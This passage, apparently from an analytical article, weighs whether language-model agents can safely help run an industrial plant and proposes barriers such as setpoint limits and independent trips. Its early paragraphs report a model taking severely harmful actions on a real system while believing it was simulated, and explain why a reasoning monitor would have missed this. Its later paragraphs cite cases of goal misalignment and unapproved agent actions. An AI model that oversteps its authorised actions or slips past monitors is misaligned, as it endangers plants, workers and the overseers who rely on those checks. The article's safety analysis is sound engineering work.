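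Recklessness is hard to separate from a wrong goal. In an MPC cost function, recklessness would be a harm term with far too small a weight, and an engineer who found it would call the objective wrong. Nobody can look up that weight in a language model, so telling the two apart depends on experiments like Anthropic's. Those experiments are informative, but Anthropic was assessing its own models. The evaluation organization METR has agreed to investigate independently.

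A plant engineer could leave the question open and still want a barrier. Suppose an agent is told that it is connected to a training simulator and asked to find out how hot the tank can get, but it is actually connected to the plant. The agent may have no reason to doubt what it was told, may explain away signs that it is false, or may give possible damage too little weight. In all three cases the water heats up in the same way, and the trip cuts off the steam at 95 °C. The tank can go from 80 to 95 °C in about two minutes, whereas Anthropic, with full records and the ability to rerun the models, needed more than a month after its first report to reach an explanation that is still partly uncertain.

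The barrier also has to be independent of the agent's account of events. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. The alarms at Buncefield had a similar defect, since they all relied on the gauge that had stuck.

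Better models reduce the problem, but a barrier is still necessary. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows a safety function to fail on at most 10% of demands. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic designed the test to reproduce the behavior, and a plant might rarely put an agent in that situation. But an engineer could not claim much risk reduction from an agent's judgment.

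### What official guidance permits

The main official document on AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with partner agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary. It allows for models that predict maintenance needs, detect faults or advise operators, and even for small pre-trained models inside local controllers.

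The guidance tells owners to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, but it doesn't call for a ban. It also tells them to set safe operating bounds and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It is firmer on safety, stating that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be too unreliable and can present invented information as fact. According to the guidance, language models are likely to be used mostly in business systems, working on data exported from the plant.

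Manual operation may be a weaker fallback than it sounds. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A plant that keeps its PID loops running underneath the AI can fall back to those loops instead.

CISA's guidance contains a table of ten AI risks for plants, including poor data, model drift, opaque decisions, false alarms and operators losing their manual skills. The table does not include an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal, though CISA does not present the list as complete. Five months later, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA also co-authored, had a heading for "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" and recommended comparing an agent's active objectives with the approved ones. Security agencies that advise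 plants therefore addressed the problem when they wrote about language-model agents, after leaving it off their list for plant AI in general.

The later guidance is also stricter. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval, and that reversibility take priority over efficiency. In a plant, reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. An operator can restore the old setpoint and return the tank to 80 °C within minutes, but an hour's product made at the wrong temperature will still be spoiled.

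Newer documents mostly extend this advice. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an agent's unapproved action as an example of goal misalignment and again recommended human approval. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October on isolating AI models during tests. The agencies also listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

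### An agent that can only propose setpoints

An engineer who wants to use a general-purpose agent anyway could let it send only numbers to the plant. The agent would read laboratory results, maintenance notes and weather forecasts, and propose a temperature setpoint for the tank. A short conventional program would accept values from 65 to 85 °C and discard everything else. The PID loop and the trip would stay as they are, and the agent would have no other connection to the plant.

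This keeps most of the classical protections. As long as the tank behaves as modelled, no sequence of accepted setpoints can take the water above about 87 °C, whatever the agent's goal is and whatever it has concluded about its surroundings. The worst case is a jump from 65 to 85 °C, which overshoots by a little less than 2 °C and does not trigger the alarm at 88 °C.

Like the trip, the limits can't stop an agent from pursuing a wrong goal within the permitted range, for example by always proposing 65 °C to save steam. The remedy is to measure the product and compare it with what the owner wants, independently of the agent.

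Fixed limits also become less reliable as the number of setpoints grows, because values that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, water may boil when a high temperature is combined with a low flow, even if that temperature is safe at full flow and that flow is safe at a moderate temperature. The cooling plants in Luo and colleagues' trials had 12 adjustable settings. Testing just the highest and lowest value of each setting would mean checking 4,096 combinations.

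Human approval is a weaker safeguard when proposals are frequent. An agent that makes a proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day. If 1% are bad and the operator misses one in ten of those, about two bad proposals are approved each week. One in ten is the miss rate HSE typically assumes for responses to alarms, and operators who have approved thousands of good proposals may well miss more. The agent's explanations could make this worse, as could a well-argued request to widen the limits. The people who set the limits should therefore rely on plant data that the agent cannot alter.

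The arrangement also removes much of the reason to use a general-purpose agent. If the tank's feed pump stops, the right response is to shut off the steam and start a spare pump, which the agent can't do by choosing a setpoint between 65 and 85 °C. Honeywell aims its product at such abnormal situations because ordinary control systems already handle steady operation well. An MPC program or a specialized optimizer can choose setpoints for steady operation without a language model. The agent's main advantage would be using information that those programs can't read, such as a technician's note that the catalyst is aging. It could then propose 84 °C instead of 80 °C. If the catalyst later needed 87 °C, an engineer would have to review the limit first.

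A compromise based on Honeywell's checked procedures would let the agent also choose from a list of procedures that the plant's experts have approved. The experts could examine 40 procedures individually, but there are 1,560 ways to run two different ones in sequence, and the second might be unsafe in the state that the first leaves behind. They could require the plant to return to a known state between procedures, but this would slow the response. The agent still could not handle a fault for which nobody had written a procedure.
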